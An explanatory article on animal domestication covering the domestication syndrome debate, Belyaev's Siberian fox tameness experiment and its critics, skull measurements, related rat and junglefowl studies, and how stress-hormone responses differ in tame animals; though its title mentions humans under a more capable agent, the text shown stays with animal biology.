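# How domestication changes animals' brains, wariness and independence, and what this suggests about humans under a more capable agent

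## What domestication changes in animals

Domestication is lasting genetic change in a population that lives and breeds under human management. Familiar domestic animals include dogs, sheep, goats, cattle, pigs, cats and chickens. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, place the archaeological record of domestic animals and plants within about the last 20,000 years, or about 3% of the time that humans have existed as a species. Humans, livestock and pets now make up 94% of the weight of all mammals on Earth.

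Domesticated animals differ from their wild relatives in ways that look similar across species. They tend to be calmer near people and to have smaller brains for their body size. Many have white patches, shorter faces or a longer breeding season. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome, but they disagree about how far it extends and even whether it exists.

### Taming, captivity and domestication

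Domestication changes what animals inherit, whereas taming changes only the individual. A hand-reared cheetah may tolerate people for life, but its cubs do not inherit that tolerance, so people must tame each one. Domesticated animals are not always gentle, and the Spanish fighting bull, for example, belongs to a domesticated species.

Captivity also differs from domestication. Tigers breed readily in zoos without having become domesticated, and people who keep endangered species often pair the animals to preserve genetic diversity and limit selection. Lord and colleagues add that many captive populations would die out without newcomers, and that foxes that escape from fur farms can still thrive in the wild.

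Tameness means low fear of humans and low aggression towards them, as measured by a behavioural test such as putting a gloved hand in the animal's cage. Wariness is the broader readiness to detect, avoid or flee from any possible danger. A hen can be tame and still run for cover when a hawk flies over.

Scholars have never agreed on one definition of domestication. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, collected about fifty published definitions and sorted them by nine questions, including whether the change must be heritable, whether it must benefit people and whether one organism must control the other. The oldest dispute is over control. In the nineteenth century the usual criterion was reproduction under human control, according to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance* (2026). Lord and colleagues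 object that roughly four in five of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. They would call a population domestic only if it cannot sustain itself away from environments that humans have made, a test that includes bedbugs but excludes horses. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, instead defines it as a partnership in which one species controls the fitness of another to gain resources or services, so some insects count as domesticators too. Work on behaviour and brains, such as *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* (2025), stays closer to the older sense, treating domestication as genetic and bodily change in response to life under human supervision.

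### What to compare a domestic animal with

Researchers should compare a domestic population with its wild ancestor, but that ancestor is almost never available. No one stored samples of the first sheep to be domesticated, for example. Lord and colleagues make an exception for long experiments in which researchers store samples of the starting population. In one of these, biologists selected yeast for fast growth over about 10,000 generations and could compare late cells with early ones.

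Researchers usually substitute the closest living wild relative for the ancestor, but that relative has also been evolving since the two populations split. Modern dogs do not descend from the same lineage as modern wolves, as Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) point out in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, and their actual ancestor may have been a Pleistocene wolf closer in size to a village dog. For pigs, it is even harder to choose which wild boar to compare them with. The first domestic pigs in western Eurasia came from Near Eastern wild boar, then interbred with European boar until almost none of the original ancestry remained. In the nineteenth century, Europeans imported East Asian pigs, which now account for more than 30% of the ancestry of most commercial pigs.

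A few cases offer clearer evidence. *To Tame a Songbird* (2025) is about the Bengalese finch, a cage bird whose wild ancestor, the white-backed munia, still lives across East Asia. Bird keepers brought munias to Japan about 250 years ago, and patchy plumage appeared in the captive birds a little over a century later.

Comparing breeds with wild animals can also mislead. A pug differs from a wolf partly because of domestication and partly because of much later breeding for looks, and the comparison alone doesn't show which caused a given difference. Lord and colleagues therefore distinguished breeds from ordinary domesticated populations, such as free-living dogs and cats, and asked whether a trait also occurs in those populations.

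### Unconscious and methodical selection

Charles Darwin divided domestication into a phase of unconscious selection and a later phase of methodical selection, as Gleeson and Wilson (2023) recount in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. Selection is unconscious when people change a population without meaning to. Animals that panic near a settlement leave or fail to breed there, while calmer ones eat the scraps and raise more young. Selection becomes methodical once people choose breeding stock with a result in mind, which eventually produces pedigree breeds.

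The unconscious phase could last a long time. Dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, more than 500 years before chickens became part of the human diet. *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons* (2025) describes this phase as natural selection, in which animals with a weaker urge to flee or fight do best near people, where refuse provides food and large predators stay away. Sánchez-Villagra, Geiger and Schneider (2016), in *The taming of the neural crest*, describe two other routes to domestication. Hunters of some prey animals moved from managing game to managing herds and then to controlling breeding. Later, people domesticated other species quickly and on purpose, using what they had learned from earlier ones.

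Geneticists also distinguish domestication traits, which arose in the early phase of domestication, from improvement traits, which breeders added later, often in a single breed. Improvement traits include high milk yield in cattle, fine wool in sheep and flat faces in some dog breeds. A theory of the syndrome doesn't need to account for these traits because, as Gleeson and Wilson argue, deliberate choice already fully explains them.

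Telling whether a trait was selected early in domestication or later is harder than the definitions suggest, because strong marks of selection on a gene don't show when the selection happened. In chickens, *TSHR* and *BCO2* (a variant of which alters skin colour) both carry such marks, but ancient DNA dates the selection to long after early domestication, as Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) note in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*.

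### The syndrome and its traits

Darwin wrote of "correlated variation" in domestic animals but did not name the set of traits. The name "domestication syndrome" came from botany, where "syndrome" meant characters that regularly occur together and did not imply disease. In 1973 Harlan and colleagues described an "adaptation syndrome" in cereals, which arises because people who sow seed from the previous harvest favour plants that suit harvesting and sowing, whether or not they intend to. Hammer, writing in German in 1984, used "domestication syndrome" for crops and suggested that it might fit animals too. The expression may be older, since a later botanist credited it to the Swiss botanist Albert Thellung. Its use for animals grew sharply after Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014) adopted it in *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, which also listed the species in which each trait occurs.

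| Trait | Where Wilkins and colleagues list it | How widespread it looks on closer inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Tameness | All domesticated species | The most consistent change of all |
| Smaller brain or braincase | 17 mammals, from rat to horse | Widely reported; Lord and colleagues found good evidence relative to body size only in pigs |
| Changed colour, especially white patches | 18 mammals | Very common; well documented outside breeds in cats and dogs |
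| Shorter face | 8 mammals | Patchy; domestic cats have the same skull shape as African wildcats |
| Smaller teeth | Mouse, dog and pig | Few species, little primary data |
| More frequent breeding cycles | 8 mammals | Clear in dogs, slight in cats |
| Floppy ears | 8 mammals | Mostly a breed trait, except in dogs |
| Curly tail | Dog, fox and pig | Changes to the tail bones known only from breeds |

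The species counts in the middle column come from many separate reports of uneven quality, some without figures for how common the trait is. Lord and colleagues compared ten published lists of syndrome traits in 2019 and found no trait that appeared in all ten. Coat colour appeared in eight, and brain size and jaw length in seven each. They also reviewed the literature on seven well-studied mammals and found that most of the traits either occurred only in breeds or lacked published data. Missing data are not evidence against a trait, though, and a reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), called their criteria too restrictive.

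Even defenders of the domestication syndrome have shortened its list of traits. Johnsson and colleagues keep tameness, body size, brain size and colour, which have changed in almost every domestic animal, and drop floppy ears and curly tails as peculiar to certain species. They also warn that a trait can change in many species without changing in the same way, as skull shape has in domestic mammals. Sánchez-Villagra and colleagues found the full set of traits only in dogs. Darwin claimed in the *Origin of Species* that every domestic animal has drooping ears "in some country", and the ears have been the popular emblem of domestication ever since. But a trait found in some local breed says little about what happened when the species first came to live with people. Tameness, colour and, more debatably, brain size are stronger evidence of what domestication changes.

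### Four terms from genetics

Heritability, written *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is due to additive genetic differences, meaning those whose effects simply add up. Height is the everyday example. Among children who all eat well, most of the differences in height are genetic; put half of the children on a poor diet and the heritability falls, though nobody's genes have changed. Breeders care about the figure because it predicts how fast a population will move. If the chosen parents exceed the average by an amount *S*, their offspring should exceed it by

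*R* = *h*² × *S*.

With a heritability of 0.3, parents that score ten points above the average have young that score about three points above it.

Pleiotropy occurs when one genetic variant affects several traits. The variant that makes some cats white all over also makes many of them deaf. Linkage occurs when different variants are inherited together because they lie close to each other on a chromosome. Haemophilia and red-green colour blindness run together in some families because their genes are close together on the X chromosome, and neither condition causes the other.

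A correlated response is a change in a trait that nobody selected, caused by selection on another trait. For example, a farmer who breeds only from the heaviest hens will also get larger eggs. The cause can be pleiotropy, in which one genetic variant affects several traits, or linkage, in which separate variants lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. Johnsson and colleagues report that several domestication traits in crossbred chickens at first mapped to the same places in the genome, as if single variants controlled them all. Further generations of crossing gave the chromosomes more chances to exchange pieces, and showed that these places held separate variants side by side. Over enough generations, such exchanges can separate linked traits, but they can't separate the effects of a pleiotropic variant.

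### Three routes to a changed animal

If a domestic bird is slower to notice danger than its wild relative, one possible cause is selection. The calmest birds may have left the most young, either because people chose them or because nervous birds bred badly near people. Selection may have favoured slowness to notice danger directly, or favoured another trait that tends to be inherited with it. This change is genetic and can be fast when the population already contains plenty of variation.

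Relaxed selection, by contrast, is the weakening of a pressure that had maintained a trait. An inattentive chick that a hawk would kill in the wild can survive and breed in captivity, so variants that dull the senses can accumulate even though nothing favours them. This tends to be slower than selection for a trait because it depends on mutation and chance. However, if the lost ability took many resources to maintain, animals that devote less to it gain an advantage, which is again selection for a trait. Relaxed selection and selection for a trait usually occur together. *To Tame a Songbird* describes domestication as a weakening of pressures from the wild environment, often accompanied by stronger new ones from close contact with people.

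The bird may also be slow for reasons that are not genetic. Diet, confinement and constant human company affect every captive animal during its lifetime, including one recently caught in the wild. Darwin relied partly on this idea when he suggested that gentler "conditions of living" had induced the traits of domestic animals, but he could not establish how much arose anew in each generation and how much had become hereditary. The ethologist Edward Price's influential definition of domestication also includes these lifetime effects. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) prefers a newer definition that excludes them because all captive animals share them.

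Breeding seasons can change through genetics or food supply. Wolves breed in a single short season each year even in captivity, while female dogs come into heat every eight months on average, so the difference is mainly genetic. Wild boar also breed seasonally, but they breed all year if there is enough food. Plentiful food could therefore cause year-round litters in farm pigs that look like the result of thousands of years of selective breeding.

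Raising wild and domestic young under identical conditions reveals most of the effects of an animal's own lifetime, because the differences that remain are largely inherited. It does not show whether those inherited differences come from selection or relaxed selection. To separate the two, researchers need two lines kept in the same cages on the same food, with only one selected for the trait. The Siberian fox experiment came close to this design. Both lines lived in captivity, and researchers chose which foxes to breed in the selected line by how they responded to a human hand.

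## The Siberian fox experiment and selection for tameness

Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. The silver fox is a dark form of the red fox that farmers raise for its fur. Belyaev lost his post as head of a fur-breeding department in Moscow in 1948 because he was committed to orthodox genetics at a time when Trofim Lysenko's anti-Darwinian doctrine prevailed. He continued his genetic research by presenting it as animal physiology, then moved to Novosibirsk in Siberia, where he directed the Institute of Cytology and Genetics from 1959 until his death in 1985. His colleague Lyudmila Trut then took over the experiment.

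Belyaev wanted to know why animals as different as pigs and dogs had changed in similar ways. According to *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), he thought tameness had mattered most in every species, because the animals had to cope with living among people. Genes that make an animal calm or hostile act through hormones and neurotransmitters, which also help regulate its development. Choosing calm parents should therefore shift the timing of development, and with it the coat, ears, tail and breeding season. If Belyaev was right, a breeder who selected for tameness alone would also get the rest of the domestication syndrome.

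### Founders, tests and breeding lines

Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Trut acknowledges that these foxes were already tamer than wild ones, because farmers had kept foxes since the beginning of the twentieth century. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020) report in *Human Social Evolution* that most of the foxes still responded to people with fear, aggression or both, and only a few were calm enough to explore the experimenter's hand.

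Belyaev used farm foxes, so he skipped the harshest stage of domestication, when wild animals are first brought into captivity. Trut's group later caught 50 river otters, and only eight, all weakly defensive, produced young for the next generation. Among wild-caught rats, 14% had offspring that lived to adulthood. Captivity can therefore select for calm animals before anyone chooses which ones to breed.

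In the simplest version of the tameness test, an experimenter puts a gloved hand into a young fox's cage and notes the reaction. Trut describes a longer routine that starts when a pup is one month old. The experimenter offers the pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where it can go to another pup instead. This is repeated every month until the pup is six or seven months old, and the fox is then graded. Class III foxes flee or bite when handled, Class II foxes put up with handling but aren't friendly, and Class I foxes wag their tails and whine. In the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

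The experimenters did not train the foxes. Pups stayed with their mothers for up to two months, then with their littermates. From three months, each had its own cage and only brief, timed contact with people, because a high tameness score might otherwise have reflected frequent petting.

The sources give similar figures for the share of foxes the researchers allowed to breed. Trut gives 4–5% of males and about 20% of females for the years shortly before 1999. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021) gives about 5% of males and 20% of females per generation. Shilton and colleagues say that roughly the tamest 10% bred, without separating the sexes. Trut's figures come to about 12% overall if there were equal numbers of males and females.

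The institute also kept an unselected population of farm foxes for comparison and bred another line from the most aggressive animals. The researchers swapped cubs between tame and aggressive mothers (Simpson, 2020, *Fear and Foxes*), and the cubs grew up to behave like their genetic parents rather than their foster mothers. They also moved embryos between tame and aggressive females to check whether the womb affected behaviour. From this work and from crosses between foxes that behaved differently, Trut's group concluded that genes determined about 35% of the variation in how defensively a fox reacted to an experimenter.

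To limit inbreeding, the breeders periodically brought in foxes from commercial farms. Trut reports inbreeding coefficients between 0.02 and 0.07, so for any given gene, a pup had a 2–7% chance of inheriting copies of the same ancestral gene from both parents.

### What changed, and in how many foxes

Undark's *Did That Fox Just Wag Its Tail?* recounts that in the spring of 1963, a three-week-old pup called Ember wagged his tail as Trut approached his cage. The elite class made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations. Stress hormone levels fell, and pups began to fear unfamiliar things at a later age. Some tame foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time, but all came back. Trut says in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that the line had gone through 58 generations of selection by early 2017.

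New physical traits began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations. White patches came first, then floppy ears and rolled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter tails and legs, or jaws that did not meet properly.

Some later accounts make these changes sound faster and more general than they were. *The domestication of the larynx* places white spots, floppy ears and curly tails within the first six generations, and describes unusual dog-like traits as widespread after generation 42. In 1999 Trut called the new traits "still fairly rare", with most occurring at rates from a few per hundred foxes to a few per ten thousand. Lord and colleagues collected the published frequencies for their 2019 critique and checked whether each trait had already appeared on the fox farms of Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where the foxes' ancestors had lived.

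| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Known earlier on Prince Edward Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | No record |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

White patches and curled tails were roughly ten times as common in the tame line, but the rate of drooping ears differed by only six foxes in 10,000. The ear figure includes any pup whose ears still drooped after three weeks, whether or not they drooped in adulthood. Lord and colleagues found no report of statistical significance for any of these comparisons. The tail figure is also ambiguous because foxes raise their tails when excited, so a curved, upright tail may reflect a fox's mood rather than a change in its bones.

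Reproduction changed slightly. Tame foxes matured about a month earlier than the others, and a few females mated outside the normal season or twice in one year. No pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood, so the tame foxes didn't give fur farmers the second yearly litter they had sought for decades without success. Trut also reports that litters were larger by one pup on average, but Lord and colleagues report no increase in fecundity.

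### How fast selection should work

Tameness rose within a few generations, which need not be surprising given the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*² × *S*. The selection differential *S* is how much tamer the parents were than average, and the response *R* is the part of that difference that passes to their offspring, a fraction *h*². The rest came from upbringing, luck or combinations of genes that break up when the animals breed.

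To find *S* for the foxes, suppose that tameness follows a bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The top 5% of a bell curve lie on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20% lie 1.40 above it. Pups get half of their genes from each parent, so *S* is the average of the two figures, or 1.73. With Trut's 35% as the heritability,

*R* = 0.35 × 1.73 = 0.61.

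The average pup would then be tamer than 73% of the previous generation. After three generations at this pace, the average pup would be tamer than 96–97% of the founders. Selecting the tamest 10% of both sexes, as Shilton and colleagues describe, gives almost exactly the same increase in tameness.

Trut calls the 35% "genetically determined" without saying whether it includes only additive differences, as the equation requires. If it also includes other genetic effects, heritability is lower and the response slower. The early pace cannot have lasted anyway. If elite status marks a fixed point on the bell curve, the rise in the share of elite foxes from 18% to 35% between the tenth and twentieth generations is a shift of about half a standard deviation, whereas ten generations at 0.61 standard deviations each would give a shift of about six. Selection uses up genetic variation, and newcomers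 from commercial farms would have lowered the average tameness. The test may also have distinguished poorly between very tame foxes.

A similar equation covers traits that nobody selects. When breeders select for tameness, the expected change in a second trait per generation, its correlated response, is

*CR* = *i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *r* × *σ*₂.

In this formula *i* is the selection differential in standard deviations (1.73 for the foxes), *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, *σ*₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait, and *r* is the genetic correlation, which measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together. If both traits have a heritability of 0.35 and *r* is 0.2, the second trait changes by 0.12 standard deviations per generation, a fifth as fast as tameness. If *r* is zero, the second trait changes only by chance.

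Belyaev's hypothesis therefore requires a genetic correlation between tameness and traits such as white patches. If that correlation exists, the tamest foxes within the selected line should tend to be the spotted ones, unless other influences hide the pattern. Lord and colleagues found no published data showing this for any of the physical traits. Selection for aggression should also make spotting less common, but Shilton and colleagues report white spotting in the aggressive line too. They suggest that selection may have changed the same developmental pathway in different ways in the two lines. A simpler possibility is that both lines inherited the spots from the same farm stock.

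### The Canadian ancestors

Canadian fur traders in the nineteenth century were running short of wild foxes, but captive foxes rarely bred and females often ate their young. On Prince Edward Island, Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton solved the problem by keeping foxes in large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. They had a breeding pair by 1883 and started a farm with two pairs four years later. They selected for looks from the start. Dalton wanted jet-black fur, while Oulton preferred white bars on the longer hairs.

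Lord and colleagues, who traced this history, found no record of anyone on the island deliberately selecting friendly foxes. But experts of the time linked docility with fertility, and a 1922 photograph shows the promoter Leo Frank holding a farm fox in his arms. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to establish fur farming in Russia. Tests of mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, later confirmed the link to Canada. All 24 foxes tested from the experiment carried Canadian types, mostly eastern ones.

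This history makes the rapid change in behaviour less remarkable, because Belyaev was selecting from variation that already existed in the farm foxes. Lord and colleagues compare the change to that in working dogs, where selective breeding has changed behaviour in as few as three generations.

Before Belyaev's experiment, farmers on the island had purposely bred foxes with white spots and occasionally saw adults with floppy ears, and one farm's 1913 breeding season lasted from 12 March to 4 June. Belyaev's selection therefore did not create these traits, although it could still have made them more common. Lord and colleagues allow for this by counting a trait as part of the syndrome if it appeared or rose sharply when selection for tameness began, was significantly more common in the selected population, and was associated with tameness in individual animals. None of the fox traits has met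 all three conditions.

The rise in spotting could also be due to chance. Two breeding pairs carry only eight copies of each gene, so a variant that is very rare in the wild starts at a frequency of one in eight if one founder carries a single copy. The fox population went through at least three such bottlenecks, first on Prince Edward Island, then on export to Russia and again when Belyaev picked his founders. Lord and colleagues conclude that chance alone could explain even large genetic differences between the selected and unselected foxes. Trut's low inbreeding coefficients are some evidence against this, because a population with little inbreeding usually has little random change too. However, if the breeders calculated them from the experiment's own pedigrees, they don't reflect the bottlenecks before 1959.

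Some of the remaining traits may be direct effects of low fear. Chronic stress suppresses breeding in captivity, and the unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. An early study from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year, and that a fox that grew more fearful with age stopped breeding early. The longer breeding season would then need no separate genetic explanation. Lord and colleagues add that the experimenters could see each fox's coat and tail while scoring its behaviour. Because the experimenters were looking for a link between appearance and tameness, they might have favoured dog-like animals without realizing it.

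### Replies to the critics

Trut had answered some of these objections twenty years earlier. She argued that inbreeding could not explain the new traits, because inbreeding coefficients were low and some of the traits were dominant, so the founders could not have carried them unseen. She also considered whether strong selection on any trait influenced by many genes might disrupt development and produce unusual traits at random. She wrote that the results should then depend on the starting stock, and that 130 foxes from North America would have produced a completely different set of traits. Her foxes' ancestors had come from North America, though she may not have known it.

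Her main argument was that different peoples had domesticated different species at different times and ended up with similar animals. That argument depends on the evidence for a shared syndrome, which is weak for most traits other than tameness and colour. Lord and colleagues also say that some people use the experiment in a circular argument. They take dog-like traits as proof that the foxes are domesticated, then take the foxes as proof that domestication produces those traits.

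Defenders of the domestication syndrome objected to the 2019 critique. *Straw Foxes* (2020), a letter by Zeder, an anthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, disputed the critique's evaluation of the syndrome, and Trut and colleagues sent the journal a separate letter. Lord and colleagues answered both in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020), whose subtitle calls the syndrome "An Attractive Hypothesis in Need of Evidence".

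A third letter, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, defended a syndrome with a small core of traits but conceded little evidence that pleiotropy causes it. That is a large concession for anyone who cites the foxes, because Belyaev had in mind single variants that affect both behaviour and appearance.

The rest of the disagreement is partly about definitions. The third letter treats the syndrome as a set of traits that domestic animals share, whatever the cause. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, count a trait only if the process of domestication causes it. They also point out that all domesticated animals are tame partly because people don't call a species domesticated unless it is tame. For other traits, researchers have rarely worked out how much two populations would differ if they had been separated for the same time without domestication.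 A list of shared traits can be useful without this comparison, but it can't show that selection for tameness produced the traits.

### The foxes' skulls

Belyaev called his unselected farm foxes "wild controls", which helped spread the belief that the experiment began with wild animals. Because both the selected and control foxes came from farms, comparing them cannot show what farming had already changed.

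In 1991 Trut and colleagues compared the skulls of tame and unselected foxes. The braincases of the tame foxes were about 1% narrower and lower, a difference of half a millimetre, and the males' faces were about 2% wider across the cheekbones. Other researchers took these results as evidence that selection for docility reshapes the skull, although the study had not corrected its shape measurements for size.

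Kistner and colleagues added the missing wild foxes. They measured 73 adult skulls: 30 from the tame line, 23 from the unselected population and 20 from wild foxes of eastern Canada and Maine. Trappers had caught most of the wild foxes between 1894 and 1900, in the early years of fox farming in the region. The researchers recorded the three-dimensional positions of 29 landmarks on each skull, then scaled and rotated the sets of points to fit one another as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch, called the Procrustes distance, measures the difference in shape.

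The distance was 0.039 between tame and wild foxes and 0.035 between unselected and wild foxes, but only 0.015 between the two farm populations, tame and unselected. Relative to overall skull size, wild foxes had braincases about 7% wider, snouts about 2% longer and an internal volume about 7% larger than farm foxes. Tame and unselected foxes did not differ detectably in any of these measurements.

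Decades of intense selection for tameness thus changed the skull much less than whatever made farm foxes differ from wild ones. Kistner and colleagues do not identify that cause, but they consider inbreeding, the small number of founders, and the possibility that fur farmers unintentionally bred from docile foxes. City foxes have shorter, wider snouts than rural foxes, possibly because of their diet, so living near people may change a skull without any breeding programme.

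The samples were too small to rule out slight effects of selection for tameness. The 95% confidence interval for braincase width ran from 2.5% narrower in tame foxes to 3.5% wider, so the study could easily have missed the 1% difference reported in 1991. An effect of that size would still be small compared with the 7% difference between farm and wild foxes. It would also make skull shape a poor guide to how tame an extinct population was.

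### Rats, mink and junglefowl

The published results describe only one line of foxes selected for tameness. If several separate lines had all developed white patches, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Experiments on other species are the nearest substitute for those additional fox lines.

In the 1970s the Novosibirsk institute began breeding one line of brown rats for tameness towards people and another for aggression. *The domestication of the larynx* describes this as a successful repeat of the fox experiment with wild-caught animals, which also produced changes in behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry that had not been selected for. According to Lord and colleagues, though, the founders came from rats that already lived close to people. Behaviour changed significantly within 13 generations, much as it had in the foxes.

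The rats provide a direct test of whether tameness and white spotting share a genetic cause. Researchers crossed the tame and aggressive lines and traced which stretches of chromosome went with each trait in the descendants. White spotting and low fear were not inherited together, so the two traits have separate genetic causes in these rats. *Facial shape differences between rats selected for tame and aggressive behaviors* compared the faces of the two lines, and Kistner and colleagues cite it as showing that the skulls did not become more female-like, a change Trut had described in male foxes. After 64 generations, the four strongest candidate genes for tameness in the rats did not overlap with the candidates from the foxes, as Simpson notes, so selection can evidently produce similar behaviour through different genes.

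Researchers in Novosibirsk and Denmark have also studied American mink, which are also farmed for fur. As with the foxes, comparing lines of farm mink can show what selection on behaviour changed, but finding out what farming had already changed requires a comparison with wild mink. Lord, Larson and Karlsson regard ranch mink as an artificially selected wild population rather than a true domesticate.

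Researchers bred one line of red junglefowl for high fear of humans and another for low fear. Red junglefowl are the ancestors of chickens, so the selected birds can be compared with their domestic relatives. After only five generations, hypothalamus cells from the two lines differed at 22 places in the genome in DNA methylation, a chemical marking that can affect how active a gene is. Shilton and colleagues note that some of these places were linked to the stress response.

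The experiments measure different kinds of tameness. Gleeson and Wilson note that the junglefowl researchers looked for reduced fear of humans, while the rat researchers looked for a lack of aggressive and defensive reactions. The fox test combines the two and, in its highest grades, also counts active friendliness. So a bird that stays calm near a person and a fox that whines for attention may differ from their wild relatives in quite different ways.

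## How fear and stress responses are reduced

A tame fox that stays calm when a gloved hand enters its cage may not see the hand as a threat, or it may see a threat but react only weakly. The glove test cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it measures only behavior. Researchers therefore also measure stress hormones and examine the parts of the brain that control fear and aggression.

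### From a threat to cortisol and back

Danger sets off two responses in a mammal's body. Within seconds, sympathetic nerves speed up the heart and make the adrenal medulla, the core of each adrenal gland, release adrenaline. The HPA axis, named after the hypothalamus, pituitary and adrenal glands, takes minutes. It is a chain of hormones:

1. When the brain registers a threat, neurons in the hypothalamus release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH).
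2. CRH makes the pituitary, a gland just below the brain, release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the blood. Vasopressin, another hormone from the hypothalamus, strengthens the effect. Pituitary cells make ACTH by cutting up a larger protein called POMC.
3. ACTH binds to receptors in the adrenal cortex, the outer layer of the adrenal glands, which then produces cortisol. Rats and birds mainly produce a close relative, corticosterone.
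4. Cortisol makes the liver release glucose and slows its uptake by other tissues, which leaves more fuel for the brain.
5. Cortisol also acts on the hypothalamus, which then releases less CRH. This negative feedback, which *Neurobiology of Aggressive Behavior* describes as automatic, keeps the response from running on.

The axis is also active when an animal is not stressed. CRH release is highest in the morning and lowest at night, so samples taken at different hours are hard to compare. Researchers also need to distinguish an animal's resting cortisol from the rise that follows a fright, since either could change without the other.

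A tame animal could differ at any step of the chain, and measuring ACTH and cortisol together helps to locate the difference. If only the adrenal glands responded weakly, cortisol would be low, the hypothalamus would receive less feedback, and ACTH would rise to compensate. Tame foxes have low levels of both hormones, so the difference more likely lies in the pituitary or the brain.

### Stress hormones in the foxes

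Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes*, compared eight females from each of the tame, aggressive and unselected populations in Novosibirsk. They shut each fox in a carrier for ten minutes and took blood a week before, immediately after and two hours later. The tame foxes had the lowest cortisol all three times, and confinement did not detectably raise it. In the unselected and aggressive foxes, cortisol rose after confinement and fell again within two hours.

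This result is more informative than most because the study included unselected foxes. Many fox studies compare only the tame and aggressive lines, so a difference could mean that the tame line became calmer or that the aggressive line became more reactive. Here the unselected foxes still responded to confinement, so the tame line must have changed. But with only eight animals per group, the study could have missed a small rise.

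Blood glucose, which cortisol helps to raise, was also lower in the tame foxes at rest. After confinement it rose only in the aggressive foxes, and the rise did not appear until the two-hour sample. Gulevich and colleagues injected glucose into five females from each group and found no overall difference in how fast the two groups cleared it. The tame foxes therefore probably have lower levels because they release less glucose rather than use it faster, although five animals per group is a small sample.

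An earlier comparison used ordinary Finnish farm foxes as the unselected group. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that foxes descended from a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations had lower cortisol than the farm foxes, both before and after people caught and restrained them. Their body temperature also rose less, and they were more willing to eat with a person nearby. Crosses between the two groups gave intermediate results, as expected if the difference is inherited and depends on many genes with small effects.

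### How tame foxes release less ACTH

According to the University of Illinois, tame foxes have less ACTH in their blood than aggressive foxes, but earlier studies found the same amount in the pituitaries of both lines. The POMC gene is also equally active in both. So tame foxes seem to make as much ACTH as aggressive ones, but to either release less of it or break it down faster.

Hekman, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Anterior Pituitary Transcriptome Suggests Differences in ACTH Release*, looked for the cause in the anterior pituitary, the front part of the pituitary gland, which makes ACTH. They measured gene activity in this tissue from six tame and six aggressive foxes by counting each gene's RNA copies. Of the 18,940 active genes, 346 differed in activity between the lines, with 191 more active in aggressive foxes and 155 in tame ones. They rechecked nine of these genes with a second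 method, which confirmed the difference in eight.

Many of the 346 genes take part in exocytosis, the process by which a cell releases stored hormone through its outer membrane. Others affect how cells develop and signal to one another. Pituitary cells can change shape to signal when to release hormones. Hekman told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the tame foxes' glands may release hormones into the blood less efficiently.

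The pituitary might instead work normally but receive less CRH from the hypothalamus. That would also lower ACTH in the blood, and the changes in pituitary gene activity could then result from a calmer life. The unchanged activity of the POMC gene is some evidence against this, because CRH stimulates the production of ACTH as well as its release. In Genes to Genomes' *The fox and the cranium*, Hekman calls the study correlational and names tests on living cells as the next step. Giving pituitary cells from both lines the same dose of CRH would show whether the cells themselves differ.

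ACTH may also affect behaviour without acting through cortisol. *Neurobiology of Aggressive Behavior* reports that injections of ACTH fragments made mice fight more, independently of their corticosterone levels. Lower ACTH could therefore make foxes less aggressive by itself, though nobody has shown this in foxes.

### Stress hormones in other species

Tameness and a weak hormonal response go together in rats as well as foxes. Gulevich and colleagues note that rats bred for tameness have less corticosterone in their blood than rats bred for aggression. Like many of the fox results, this comparison doesn't show whether the level fell in the tame line or rose in the aggressive one.

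*The Behavioral Endocrinology of Domestication* (Künzl and Sachser, 1999) compares guinea pigs, which were domesticated long ago, with cavies, their wild relatives. In unfamiliar surroundings, cortisol rose much less in the guinea pigs. The cavies also lived in captivity, so captivity alone does not explain the difference.

However, the wild cavy *Cavia aperea* is only a distant relative of the guinea pig. In *A Comparison of Brain Gene Expression Levels in Domesticated and Wild Animals*, Albert, Somel and colleagues (2012) examined DNA sites that varied among the animals they sampled. At 54% of the sites, all the guinea pigs carried one version and all the cavies another. The figure was below 2% for dogs and wolves, pigs and wild boar, and domestic and wild rabbits. Some of the hormonal difference between guinea pigs and cavies could therefore predate domestication.

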